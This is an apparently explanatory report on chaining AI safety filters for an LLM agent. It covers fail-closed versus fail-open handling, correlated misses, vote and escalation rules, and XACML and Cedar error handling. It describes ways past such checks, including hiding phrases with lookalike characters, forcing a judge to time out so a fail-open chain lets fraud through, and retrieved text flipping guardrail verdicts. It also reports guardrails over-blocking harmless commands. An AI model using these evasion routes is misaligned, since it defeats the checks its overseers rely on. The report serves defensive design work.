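# Chaining AI safety filters so that a failed check blocks the request

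## What a chain of safety filters is and what can come out of each check

A safety filter, also called a guardrail or check, is a component that inspects a request to an AI model, the model's answer, or an action the model proposes to take, and decides whether it may proceed. Its usable result is a verdict of either allow or block. Companies that build products on large language models (LLMs, the text-generating models behind chatbots) usually run several filters in a row, called a chain, so that if one misses a harmful request, the next may still block it.

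The filters sit outside the model, so a company can add one without altering the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters against jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its own safety training), presents this as a large part of their appeal. With a filter in place, an attacker has to get past both the filter and the model's training. But a filter is also one more program, and it can return the wrong verdict or fail to return one.

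### Kinds of filter and where they sit

The simplest filters are fixed rules, which compare the text with a list or pattern, such as banned web addresses or the format of a card number. Rules are quick and always produce the same result for the same text, but they catch only what someone thought to include. For example, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that tools that rely on databases of digital fingerprints of known child abuse images miss new and AI-generated images.

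A trained classifier is a statistical model that has learned from labelled examples to separate harmful text from harmless. It usually returns a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. A well-known example is Llama Guard, a small LLM that Meta fine-tuned on a list of hazard categories. A classifier can handle wordings that no rule anticipated, but its verdict still depends on the wording. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a shell command that deletes every file on a machine. Llama Guard's verdict depends on the text around the command, although the deletion is irreversible whatever that text is.

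An LLM judge is a language model prompted with a written policy and told to answer with a verdict. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a judge that inspects what programmers send to AI coding assistants and blocks prompts that would leak confidential data. The judge must give its decision as a single structured record. A judge can use context that rules and classifiers ignore, such as whether a refund fits a shop's terms, and its owner can change the policy by editing a paragraph. But it adds delay and expense, and it makes the program depend on a second model, whose reply may come late or in a form the program cannot read.

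Wang and colleagues similarly divide the field into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based filters. The last two categories overlap, since Llama Guard, for example, is an LLM used as a classifier.

Any of these filters can inspect the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before the user sees it. Wang and colleagues add a position inside the model, where a filter reads the model's internal signals as it works, but a company that uses a rented model over the internet usually has no access to those signals. For a model that can act, the most important position is just before a tool call, which is the model's request that another program do something, such as send an e-mail or pay out money. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) puts its rules there and gives each one the agent's plan, the proposed call and its arguments.

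OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, recommends putting checks next to any tool that has side effects, because a tool call in the middle of a workflow can otherwise skip both the input and output filters. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, input filters run only for the first agent in a workflow, and output filters run only for the agent that writes the final answer.

### One refund request, step by step

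As an example, an invented online shop has a customer-service agent that answers questions and can issue refunds. All figures about the shop are illustrative. Its chain of safety filters has five steps.

| Step | What it is | Where it runs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser | Rewrite step | Before the model | Cleaned text |
| Personal-data masker | Rewrite step | Before the model | Text with placeholders |
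| Pattern rules | Fixed rules | Before the model | Allow or block |
| Content classifier | Trained classifier | Before the model | Allow or block |
| Refund judge | LLM judge | Before the tool call | Allow or block |

A customer writes that order 48213 arrived broken, asks for her 60 dollars back and adds her e-mail address. The normaliser removes invisible characters from the message and replaces letters from other alphabets that look Latin with standard ones. Without it, anyone could hide a forbidden phrase from the pattern rules by spelling it with such characters, and Wang and colleagues list this kind of obfuscation among the established jailbreak methods. The masker replaces the e-mail address with a placeholder and leaves the order number, which the agent needs. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its library of ready-made filters also suggests masking before the call to the model. The normaliser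 and the masker are both rewrite steps, meaning they change the text and return no verdict.

The pattern rules search for phrases from past attacks, find none and return "allow". The classifier scores the message 0.04, and the shop blocks only scores of 0.5 or higher, so the classifier also returns "allow".

Now the model reads the message, looks up the order, drafts a reply and proposes a tool call to refund 60 dollars on order 48213. The judge receives the proposed call with the order record and the shop's refund terms. The order exists, it cost 60 dollars and it arrived last week. The judge returns "allow", and the payment system pays the refund only after that. The shop in this example has no filter on the outgoing reply, but a real shop would probably run the classifier again there.

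### A wrong verdict and a missing one

Suppose instead that the parcel arrived intact, the customer made the story up, and the judge still returns "allow". This is a miss, which means the filter ran normally but let something harmful through.

A false block occurs when a working filter stops something harmless. For example, a customer might write that her new blender "nearly killed" her, and the classifier might mistake this for violent content and block the message. False blocks can outnumber misses. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) examined the mistakes of AGrail, a guardrail for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found mostly false blocks. In fifteen cases, AGrail had flagged harmless diagnostic commands because they contained risky-looking terms such as "logs" or "errors".

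Now suppose that the judge's server is overloaded and ten seconds pass without a reply. The judge has made no error of judgement, because there is no judgement. This outcome is no verdict, and it covers every case in which a filter crashes, runs out of time, returns something the program cannot use, or never runs at all. The refund may be owed or it may be fraud, and the shop has learned nothing either way. (Rewrite steps can break down too, and then the later filters receive raw text, or none.)

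To measure a filter's accuracy, testers run it on examples with known answers and count the violations it misses and the harmless cases it blocks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested one version of Llama Guard this way, and it missed 15% of a curated set of violations and blocked 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a test in which hostile instructions are hidden in the data an agent reads, the same filter missed 46% of violations and blocked 10% of harmless cases. The paper attributes this to categories of harmful content applying only partly to breaches of an agent's rules. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the filter and type of harm tested, so a shop worried about refund fraud would have to test its filter on refund fraud.

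Those percentages don't measure how often the filter returns nothing. A judge with a perfect test score may still time out on one call in thirty when traffic is heavy.

The standard measures also don't count checks that crash or time out as a separate outcome. Wang and colleagues propose a framework that counts successful attacks, attacks that pass the filter and harmless queries that the filter blocks, and also measures delay and memory use. The delay measure comes closest to capturing failed checks, but it is a difference between average response times, and an average can look normal even when a few calls in a hundred exceed the time limit. If a filter crashes during such a test and the program lets the attack through, the test counts a successful attack and doesn't distinguish the crash from a case where the filter ran but missed the attack. The evaluation tool that OpenAI ships with its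 filter library likewise works from labelled examples. Its benchmark mode produces latency figures and ROC curves, which plot the share of harmful cases a filter catches against the share of harmless cases it blocks, at every possible threshold.

In the formal definition in Wang and colleagues' survey, a filter also returns one of two values, allow if it classifies the content as permissible and block otherwise. A crashed program returns neither value, so a developer has to write code to supply one, even though "otherwise", taken literally, would include a crash.

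### Fail-closed and fail-open

A required filter must return "allow" before a request can proceed. It is fail-closed if the program treats a missing verdict as "block", and fail-open if the program treats it as "allow". An advisory filter only informs or logs, so a missing verdict from it doesn't stop the request. *PolicyGuard* describes a fail-closed judge that blocks after a timeout, an unreadable reply, a network error or an unrecognised decision. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) reports a fail-open example in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, where an optional policy check allows the tool call on five of its six return paths.

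The terms "fail open" and "fail securely" come from older systems for controlling access. A US security guide for network gateways, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2015), warns that a device that fails open may let outside information in or inside information out. A device that fails securely denies all traffic after the failure.

The choice decides which kind of error the missing verdicts turn into. Say the shop's judge, in tests, misses 10% of fraudulent refund calls and falsely blocks 2% of genuine ones. In service it returns no verdict on 3% of calls, fraudulent and genuine alike. If the judge is fail-open, the share of fraudulent calls that get past it is

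0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10 = 12.7%.

If it is fail-closed, that share is 9.7%, but the share of genuine refunds that the shop refuses is

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02 ≈ 4.9%,

more than twice what the test promised. "Alike" is also a generous assumption. A fraudster who finds a way to make the judge time out has a no-verdict rate close to 100%, and against a fail-open judge nearly all of his refunds go through.

The reasoning behind fail-closed design goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder on how computers should control access to stored information. Two of its eight design principles apply directly to filters. "Fail-safe defaults", an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, means that designers should "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The system denies access by default and identifies the conditions for granting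 it. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks authority for every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance.

Under the two principles together, every refund call needs a check, and the call proceeds only if the check permits it. A judge that times out has not given permission, so the call stays refused, which is its default state, even if nobody has shown that the refund would be harmful.

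Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a flaw in a mechanism that grants permission tends to end in refusal, which people detect quickly. A flaw in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let things through, and may go unnoticed in normal use. The shop would hear within the hour if every refund failed, but it might not hear for months about refunds that went out unchecked.

Saltzer and Schroeder's advice fits AI filters imperfectly. Pattern rules and content classifiers look for known kinds of harm and pass everything else, which is the design they advise against. Fail-closed handling doesn't catch the harms these filters miss, but it does require an explicit allow verdict, so a request cannot proceed merely because nothing blocked it. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings, not absolute rules. They also counted an intruder blocking legitimate users as a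 basic kind of security violation, so a system that refuses too readily has a weakness by their standards too.

Their label, "fail-safe", has since become ambiguous. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives it two meanings. When something breaks, a fail-safe system may keep its protections, which is also called "fail-secure", or it may prevent damage to data, property or life, possibly at the cost of a security breach. Shirey calls these "opposing design alternatives" and asks writers to define the word or avoid it. The *fail safe* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives only the meaning about preventing damage. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the 1975 principle with an emergency exit, which fits both meanings because it keeps outsiders out and lets people inside leave in an emergency.

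OpenAI's guide to its filter library and Mend's *error handling* page, for a similar product, both use "fail-safe" for the mode in which a request continues after a filter breaks down. A developer who learned the word from Saltzer and Schroeder and chose that mode would get the opposite of what they taught. This report uses "fail-closed" from here on because it does not have this double meaning.

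## How much protection several imperfect filters add

Of the three filters in the shop's chain, only the refund judge helps against a customer who lies about a broken parcel. The pattern rules and the content classifier miss nearly every fraudulent claim because a polite, invented story contains nothing they check for.

Suppose the shop adds other filters that do look for refund fraud, such as a classifier trained on past claims or a second LLM judge. How much they help depends on how the shop combines the verdicts and on whether the filters miss the same frauds. The calculations below assume that every filter works and returns a verdict. In the formulas, m is a filter's miss rate and f is its false-block rate.

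### Any block, majority vote and escalation

Under the block-wins rule a single block verdict stops the request, so a harmful request gets through only if every filter misses it. If the filters make their mistakes independently, then for n filters

misses = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

false blocks = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ).

Two independent filters that each miss 10% of frauds would together miss 1%, and three would miss 0.1%. But each added filter can also block harmless requests. Five filters that each independently block 1% of harmless requests would together block 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of them.

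*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses the same formula for false alarms and notes that it requires independence. Without independence, the combined rate can lie anywhere between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates, which is 1% to 5% for the five filters. To guarantee a total of at most 1%, a team would have to hold each filter to 0.2% by raising the score at which it blocks, which would make each filter miss more. A fair comparison of one filter with five therefore keeps the total false-block rate fixed, and the gain is then smaller than the product of the miss rates suggests.

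A majority vote among three filters blocks a request when at least two of them return "block". With independent mistakes,

misses = m₁m₂ + m₁m₃ + m₂m₃ − 2m₁m₂m₃,

and the false-block formula is the same with f in place of m. Three filters that each miss 10% and falsely block 2% would miss 2.8% by majority vote and falsely block about 0.1%. Voting gives up part of the protection in exchange for far fewer false blocks.

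In an escalation, a cheap filter checks every request and passes the ones it flags to a costly filter, which makes the decision. Requests that the cheap filter does not flag go ahead. The chain therefore blocks a request only if both filters object to it:

misses = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

false blocks = f₁ × f₂.

Here m₁ and f₁ are the cheap filter's rates, and m₂ and f₂ are the costly filter's rates on the requests that reach it. The total miss rate cannot fall below m₁, because even a perfect costly filter cannot catch a fraud it never receives.

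Escalation can still be a good bargain. A flag from the cheap filter refuses nobody, so the shop can set that filter to flag very readily. Say, as an illustration, that it misses 2% of frauds and flags 15% of honest claims. The refund judge on its own missed 10% of frauds and falsely blocked 2% of honest claims. Since it now receives few honest claims, the shop can make it stricter, so that it misses only 5% of frauds and falsely blocks 6% of the honest claims it receives. The chain then misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9% of frauds and blocks 0.15 × 0.06 = 0.9% of honest claims. Both figures are better than the judge's own, and the judge has far less to read. (The honest claims that reach the judge are likely to be the odd-looking ones, so 6% may be optimistic. The judge could wrongly block about 13% of them before the shop lost its advantage on false blocks.)

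### Why filters miss the same attacks

All of these calculations assume that the filters fail independently, which is generally doubtful because some attacks are harder to catch than others. A refund claim on an order that doesn't exist is easy to catch, but a plausible story about a real order is hard for almost any filter.

For a particular attack x, let a(x) be the probability that filter A misses it, and b(x) the probability that filter B does. The overall miss rates m_A and m_B are the averages of a(x) and b(x) over all attacks. Now grant the filters as much independence as anyone could ask for, and suppose that on each particular attack they err independently. The chance that both miss attack x is then a(x) × b(x), and the average of this product over all attacks is

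P(both miss) = m_A × m_B + Cov(a, b).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. A miss by A is then evidence that the attack is hard, so B is more likely to miss it too. This makes the filters' misses dependent across the whole set of attacks, even though they are independent on each individual attack.

The result comes from work on redundant software, where engineers run several programs written to the same specification so that one can make up for another's faults. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) treats the programs as the work of programmers drawn at random from one population. Under that assumption, a(x) and b(x) are the same function, and the covariance becomes the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989)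 extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods, where inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for another.

These models describe averages over the programs that might have been written. For two existing filters, the equation follows from the definition of covariance if a and b are 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The models add an explanation of why the covariance is usually positive.

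An illustrative example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Two filters each miss 2% of easy attacks, which make up 90% of the total, and 82% of hard ones, which make up the other 10%. Each filter misses

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10%

of attacks overall. Together they miss

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%,

when independence would predict 1%. A third filter of the same kind brings the figure down to 5.5%, against a prediction of 0.1%. The table compares the arrangements, with a false-block rate of 2% for each filter. For simplicity both filters in the escalation have the same settings, which a real team would avoid.

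| Arrangement | Misses if independent | Misses with easy and hard attacks | False blocks if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Two filters, any block blocks | 1% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Three filters, any block blocks | 0.1% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| Three filters, majority vote | 2.8% | 9.3% | 0.1% |
| Two filters, escalation | 19% | 13.2% | 0.04% |

Majority voting loses almost all of its benefit here. Most of the filters are wrong on a hard attack, so the vote is wrong more often (91% of the time) than a single filter (82%). Eckhardt and Lee had already worried that several programs with the same fault could outvote the correct one. Escalation does better than it would if the filters failed independently, because it lets an attack through if either filter misses it, and fewer attacks get through in total when both filters miss the same ones.

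Adding more filters of the same kind would catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests. Ten of them under the block-wins rule would still miss 1.4% of attacks and, if their false blocks were independent, would refuse 18% of harmless requests. Attackers also look for inputs that all the filters miss, so hard attacks may make up much more than 10% of all attacks. If they made up half, each filter would miss 42% of attacks and the pair would miss 34%.

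### Choosing filters that differ

The covariance can also be negative, in which case two filters together miss fewer attacks than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose filter B misses only 2% of the attacks that are hard for A and about 11% of those that are easy for A. B still misses 10% overall, but the pair misses only 0.4%. For the shop, which attacks the judge's partner misses could therefore matter more than how many it misses.

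*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analyses combinations of methods for finding faults in a program, a task closer to filtering than writing programs is. It proves that repeating the same method never does better than independence predicts, and does worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others. The same applies to an LLM judge that checks a claim twice. Its second answer may differ by chance, but the claims it wrongly accepts the first time are the ones it is most likely to accept again. With two different methods, the result depends on the covariance between their chances of missing each fault, and a negative covariance means the pair does better than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues thought negative covariance unlikely in practice for independently written programs, but more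 plausible for fault-finding methods that target different kinds of fault.

A check that compares the claim with the courier's delivery record would probably add more protection than another judge reading the same message. The shop can later lose the diversity among its filters. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs more alike. Something similar could happen to filters if the shop retrained them all on the same list of past frauds.

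Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way, in certain cases, to distribute different methods among the versions in a chain where one success is enough, as under the block-wins rule. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule free of conditions that nobody can check in practice.

### The test with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports the classic experiment on independence. The experiment tested N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately but used the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson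 then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, based on the published failure rates. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

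Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is wrong at limited numerical precision. More than one programmer overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Similar teaching doesn't seem to explain the shared faults, since those in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. One of Knight and Leveson's explanations was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is the assumption behind the covariance formula.

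Knight and Leveson cautioned that their experiment covered a single, fairly small application, and that it showed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it fails to work. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) concluded that diverse versions clearly improve reliability somewhat, that experts disagree about how much, and that the independence assumption is untenable.

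A team has to measure the joint miss rate, which is how often every filter misses the same attack, because it cannot calculate that rate from the filters' separate miss rates. But very low joint rates are hard to measure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the failure rates life-critical software requires. Filters face a milder version of this problem. Five independent filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss one in 100,000. To support that figure directly with 95% confidence, a team would need to test about 300,000 representative attacks without a single joint miss.

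### Shared mistakes among language models

Many filters are now language models, and different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models on another set of 12,032. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the smaller group of models, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time in the larger group, where it would give 13%.

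Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and architecture. Using a judge from a different supplier therefore adds less diversity than one might hope, particularly if both suppliers' models are among the most accurate.

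The figures from Kim and colleagues are indirect evidence about chained filters, because they measure how often two models agree on questions that both got wrong. Two filters that are both wrong about a request always agree, since each can only pass or block it. A chain's protection depends on how often its filters are wrong about the same request, which these figures don't measure.

A measure described by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, comes closer. Error consistency is the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, corrected for the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance:

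(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two illustrative filters above agree on 93.5% of attacks. Independent filters with the same miss rates would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so the measure is 0.64, where 0 means independence. The shop can calculate this measure from any test in which both filters judge the same claims.

Goel and colleagues developed a version that also uses the models' probabilities for each answer. They found that leading models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that when nine models judged the answers of 39 others, the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For instance, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. The questions tested general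 knowledge and reasoning, so the result may not fully apply to safety decisions. Still, it gives the shop a reason not to build its refund judge on the same model as the agent or a closely related one.

Some questions defeat every model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in its test gave wrong answers to 160 of more than 12,000 questions. Even if each model had been wrong on 70% of the questions, independent errors would probably not have produced a single such case. (A few of the 160 may have a wrong answer key.)

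More recent results on voting are also discouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A chain that blocks a request when any filter objects can make use of a correct objection that most filters miss, but it also blocks every request that any filter flags by mistake.

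The text surrounding a request can also cause several filters to fail together. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails: three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models, prompted to act as filters. The researchers gave each guardrail 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages on related subjects. The passages did not make the queries safer, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

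The guardrails changed an average of 10.9% of their verdicts on queries, ranging from 3% to 24% by guardrail. Of these changes, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When judging answers, the guardrails changed 8.4% of their verdicts. Researchers checked a sample of 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect. Asking the models to reason harder or warning them about the extra text helped only slightly.

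These figures describe each guardrail separately. If several guardrails change their verdicts on the same queries, a chain loses more protection than one would expect from the averages, and testing queries without accompanying text would not reveal this loss. The shop's judge always reads a claim together with an order record and the refund terms, so the shop should include both when it measures the judge's misses.

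### Measurements of combined guardrails

Few tests have compared a combination of guardrails with its best member. *Online Shift Detection* makes a similar comparison, but its classifiers watch for changes in overall traffic instead of judging single requests. The best classifier alone raised the alarm in 46 of 49 cases. Adding Llama Guard and counting an alarm from either classifier raised this to 48, and a third classifier did not increase it further. The thresholds stayed the same, so the larger combinations could also raise more false alarms.

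*An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports that a panel of LLM judges improved on a safety classifier. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the area under the ROC curve for the classifier (0.94), which summarises performance at all thresholds, but an F1 score for the panel (0.91), which describes performance at one threshold. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) is better designed to measure the benefit of combining models. It fixes its combinations of medical models in advance, compares each with its best single member, and also counts "synchronized" failures.

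The most detailed evidence comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, trained to stop jailbreaks. One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer, and either can block the request. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

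In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared their version of that system with three successors. Paid testers tried to get dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the protected models. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

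| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage escalation | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Escalation with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The single exchange classifier reads each answer together with its prompt. Testers found fewer vulnerabilities per attempt in it than in the pair of separate classifiers, which suggests that one filter that sees the full context can be better than two that each see half. It also cost 50% more to run, so the team turned to escalation.

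In the two-stage system, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of the traffic to a larger classifier that uses roughly three times as much compute. The team set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from internal tests, because the larger classifier never sees the attacks that the small one misses. The system's discovery rate was about the same as the exchange classifier's, and it used less than a fifth of the compute. Escalation accounts for only part of the saving. The updated large classifier alone would have cut compute to a third, so the remaining changes account for a further factor of about 1.8.

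The last system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple statistical model that reads the protected model's internal signals. The protected model already produces these signals when it writes its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55% of the weight on the probe. On attack attempts, the scores of the probe and the larger classifier were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also reduced successful attacks more than combining the two ordinary classifiers did, as the covariance argument predicts. The probe was trained on the same conversations as the classifiers, so the difference probably came from the signals it reads, which a company that rents its model usually can't see.

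The figures for security are less certain than those for cost. If testers found high-risk vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the oldest system, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the rewards and some of the questions between rounds. Experts outside the bounty programme still found, with considerable effort, attacks on the two-stage system that worked across the forbidden questions.

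Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The improvement over that version is modest. The two-stage system without the probe refused slightly less than the final system.

During development and testing, Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could be as effective as a jailbreak. They concluded that even a perfect classifier is useless if an implementation or configuration error disables it.

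## Combining the verdicts and fixing the order

The calculations in the previous section left out filters that return no verdict. To include them, the chain needs a rule for every combination of allow, block and no verdict, as well as an order for running the filters. The order often doesn't affect the decision, but it can matter if a later step changes text that an earlier filter has already checked.

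### Two filters with three outcomes each

Suppose the shop requires a refund to be approved by both the refund judge and a filter that compares the claim with the courier's delivery record. The table gives the decision for every combination of their verdicts under the block-wins rule.

| Refund judge | Courier check | Both fail-closed | Both fail-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
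| Allow | Block | Block | Block |
| Allow | No verdict | Block | Allow |
| Block | Allow | Block | Block |
| Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Block | No verdict | Block | Block |
| No verdict | Allow | Block | Allow |
| No verdict | Block | Block | Block |
| No verdict | No verdict | Block | Allow |

The two settings give different results in three of the nine rows. In each of these, at least one verdict is missing and neither filter blocks. A block from one filter stops the refund even if the other filter has crashed. In the last row, the fail-open chain pays a refund that neither filter has checked.

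The filters can also have different settings. If the judge is fail-closed and the courier check is fail-open, the program treats a missing verdict from the judge as a block and one from the courier check as a pass, then applies the block-wins rule. A crashed judge therefore stops the refund, while a crashed courier check leaves the outcome to the judge's verdict.

Alternatively, the program could combine the outcomes first, with block outranking no verdict and no verdict outranking allow, and convert the result at the end. This produces the same table if the filters have identical settings, but it doesn't work if their settings differ, because a combined result of "no verdict" doesn't show which filter failed.

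### How XACML and Cedar handle errors

Access control languages have the same problem. Companies use them to write rules about who may do what, and an engine combines the rules into one decision. Some rules fail during evaluation, for instance because data is missing.

In XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), a standard from the OASIS consortium, a rule can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (the rule doesn't concern this request) or Indeterminate (the evaluation failed). Version 3.0 also records what the failed rule could have returned. Indeterminate{D} means it could have returned only Deny, Indeterminate{P} only Permit, and Indeterminate{DP} either one.

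XACML's version of the block-wins rule is an algorithm called deny-overrides, in which any Deny makes the result Deny. If no rule denies, a Permit combined with an Indeterminate{D}, an error in a rule that could have denied, gives Indeterminate{DP}, so the error prevents permission. But a Permit combined with an Indeterminate{P}, an error in a rule that could only have permitted, gives Permit. This is reasonable because the failed rule could not have changed the result. A safety filter can always block, so its failure should never count as Indeterminate{P}.

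An Indeterminate result must still be resolved to Permit or Deny. OASIS defines two algorithms that always return one or the other, which it says are particularly useful at the top level of a set of policies. Deny-unless-permit turns Indeterminate into Deny, so placing it around a deny-overrides group makes the group fail-closed. Permit-unless-deny turns Indeterminate into Permit, which makes the group fail-open.

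The name "deny-unless-permit" is easy to misread. If the algorithm is applied directly to three filters, a single Permit allows the request even when the other two return Deny. A chain in which every filter must allow the request needs to combine the filters' verdicts with deny-overrides first, then apply deny-unless-permit only to the combined result.

An older version of deny-overrides, which OASIS keeps for compatibility, turned an Indeterminate from any policy into Deny when combining whole policies. The newer version keeps the error visible for longer. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that extends the XACML model to formats other than XML, retains both the Indeterminate result and deny-overrides.

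Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), discards the error instead. Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids something (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*). The engine collects the policies that evaluate to true for a request and allows the request if they include at least one permit policy and no forbid policy. A policy that ends in an error has not evaluated to true, so the engine leaves it out.

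Skipping a policy that fails is fail-closed for a permit policy, because a skipped policy cannot grant anything, but fail-open for a forbid policy. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) gives an example with one policy that lets users connect to any endpoint and another that forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless a field shows that the call comes from the administrators' network. For calls from elsewhere, which the forbid policy is meant to stop, the application omits the field instead of setting it to false. The forbid policy then fails on the missing field, the engine skips it, and the call goes through.

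Cedar's documentation gives two reasons for skipping policies that produce errors. The designers considered denying a request if any policy produced an error, but an application that worked well with 100 policies might then refuse everything because the 101st had a mistake. Skipping is also more flexible, since the engine reports the errors with its decision and the application can choose to override that decision and refuse the request. One Cloud Please suggests this override as one remedy. Another is to check policies against a schema, a description of the data they may use, before deploying them. Cutler and colleagues proved that a policy that passes Cedar's validator will not hit certain errors, such as a missing attribute, if the requests and data match the schema.

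The argument about the 101st policy is strong for a large collection of written policies, many of which are irrelevant to a given request. It is weaker for a short chain of AI filters. A validator can catch a misspelled field before the policy goes live, but it can't predict whether the refund judge's server will be overloaded. Most safety filters also act as forbid policies, so a team that applied Cedar's rule to them would build a fail-open chain.

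Other engines treat failures in allow rules and deny rules differently. Cerbos, another policy engine, used to treat a condition that failed to evaluate as unsatisfied. Olivier (2026), in *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0*, explains that this is safe for an allow rule, but that a broken deny rule "quietly widens access instead of narrowing it". The August 2026 release therefore added a strict mode that denies only the actions that depend on the broken expression, which addresses much of Cedar's concern that one mistake could stop everything. Cerbos (2026) had announced in July that failed expressions in deny rules would count as true from the next version, but strict mode is optional and off by default. *xds/rbac* describes a change to gRPC-Go, a library for calls between programs, that also chooses a safe default according to whether the policy allows or denies.

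The shop could make the filters' approvals conditions of a permit policy, so that a refund needs one field recording the judge's approval and another recording the courier check's. If either field is missing, the permit policy fails and Cedar's engine skips it, so the refund stays refused unless a broader permit policy covers refunds. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes a similar setup for AI agents. Each tool call needs a matching permit policy, and if the software can't establish who the user is, it denies all tool calls.

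### Code that starts at block

A chain can apply the same idea without a policy language. The decision starts at block and changes to allow in only one place.

```
function decide(call, required):
    decision = BLOCK
    verdicts = empty table

    for each filter in required:
        try:
            verdicts[filter] = run(filter, call)
        on any error or timeout:
            verdicts[filter] = NO_VERDICT

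    if required is not empty
       and verdicts[filter] == ALLOW for every filter in required:
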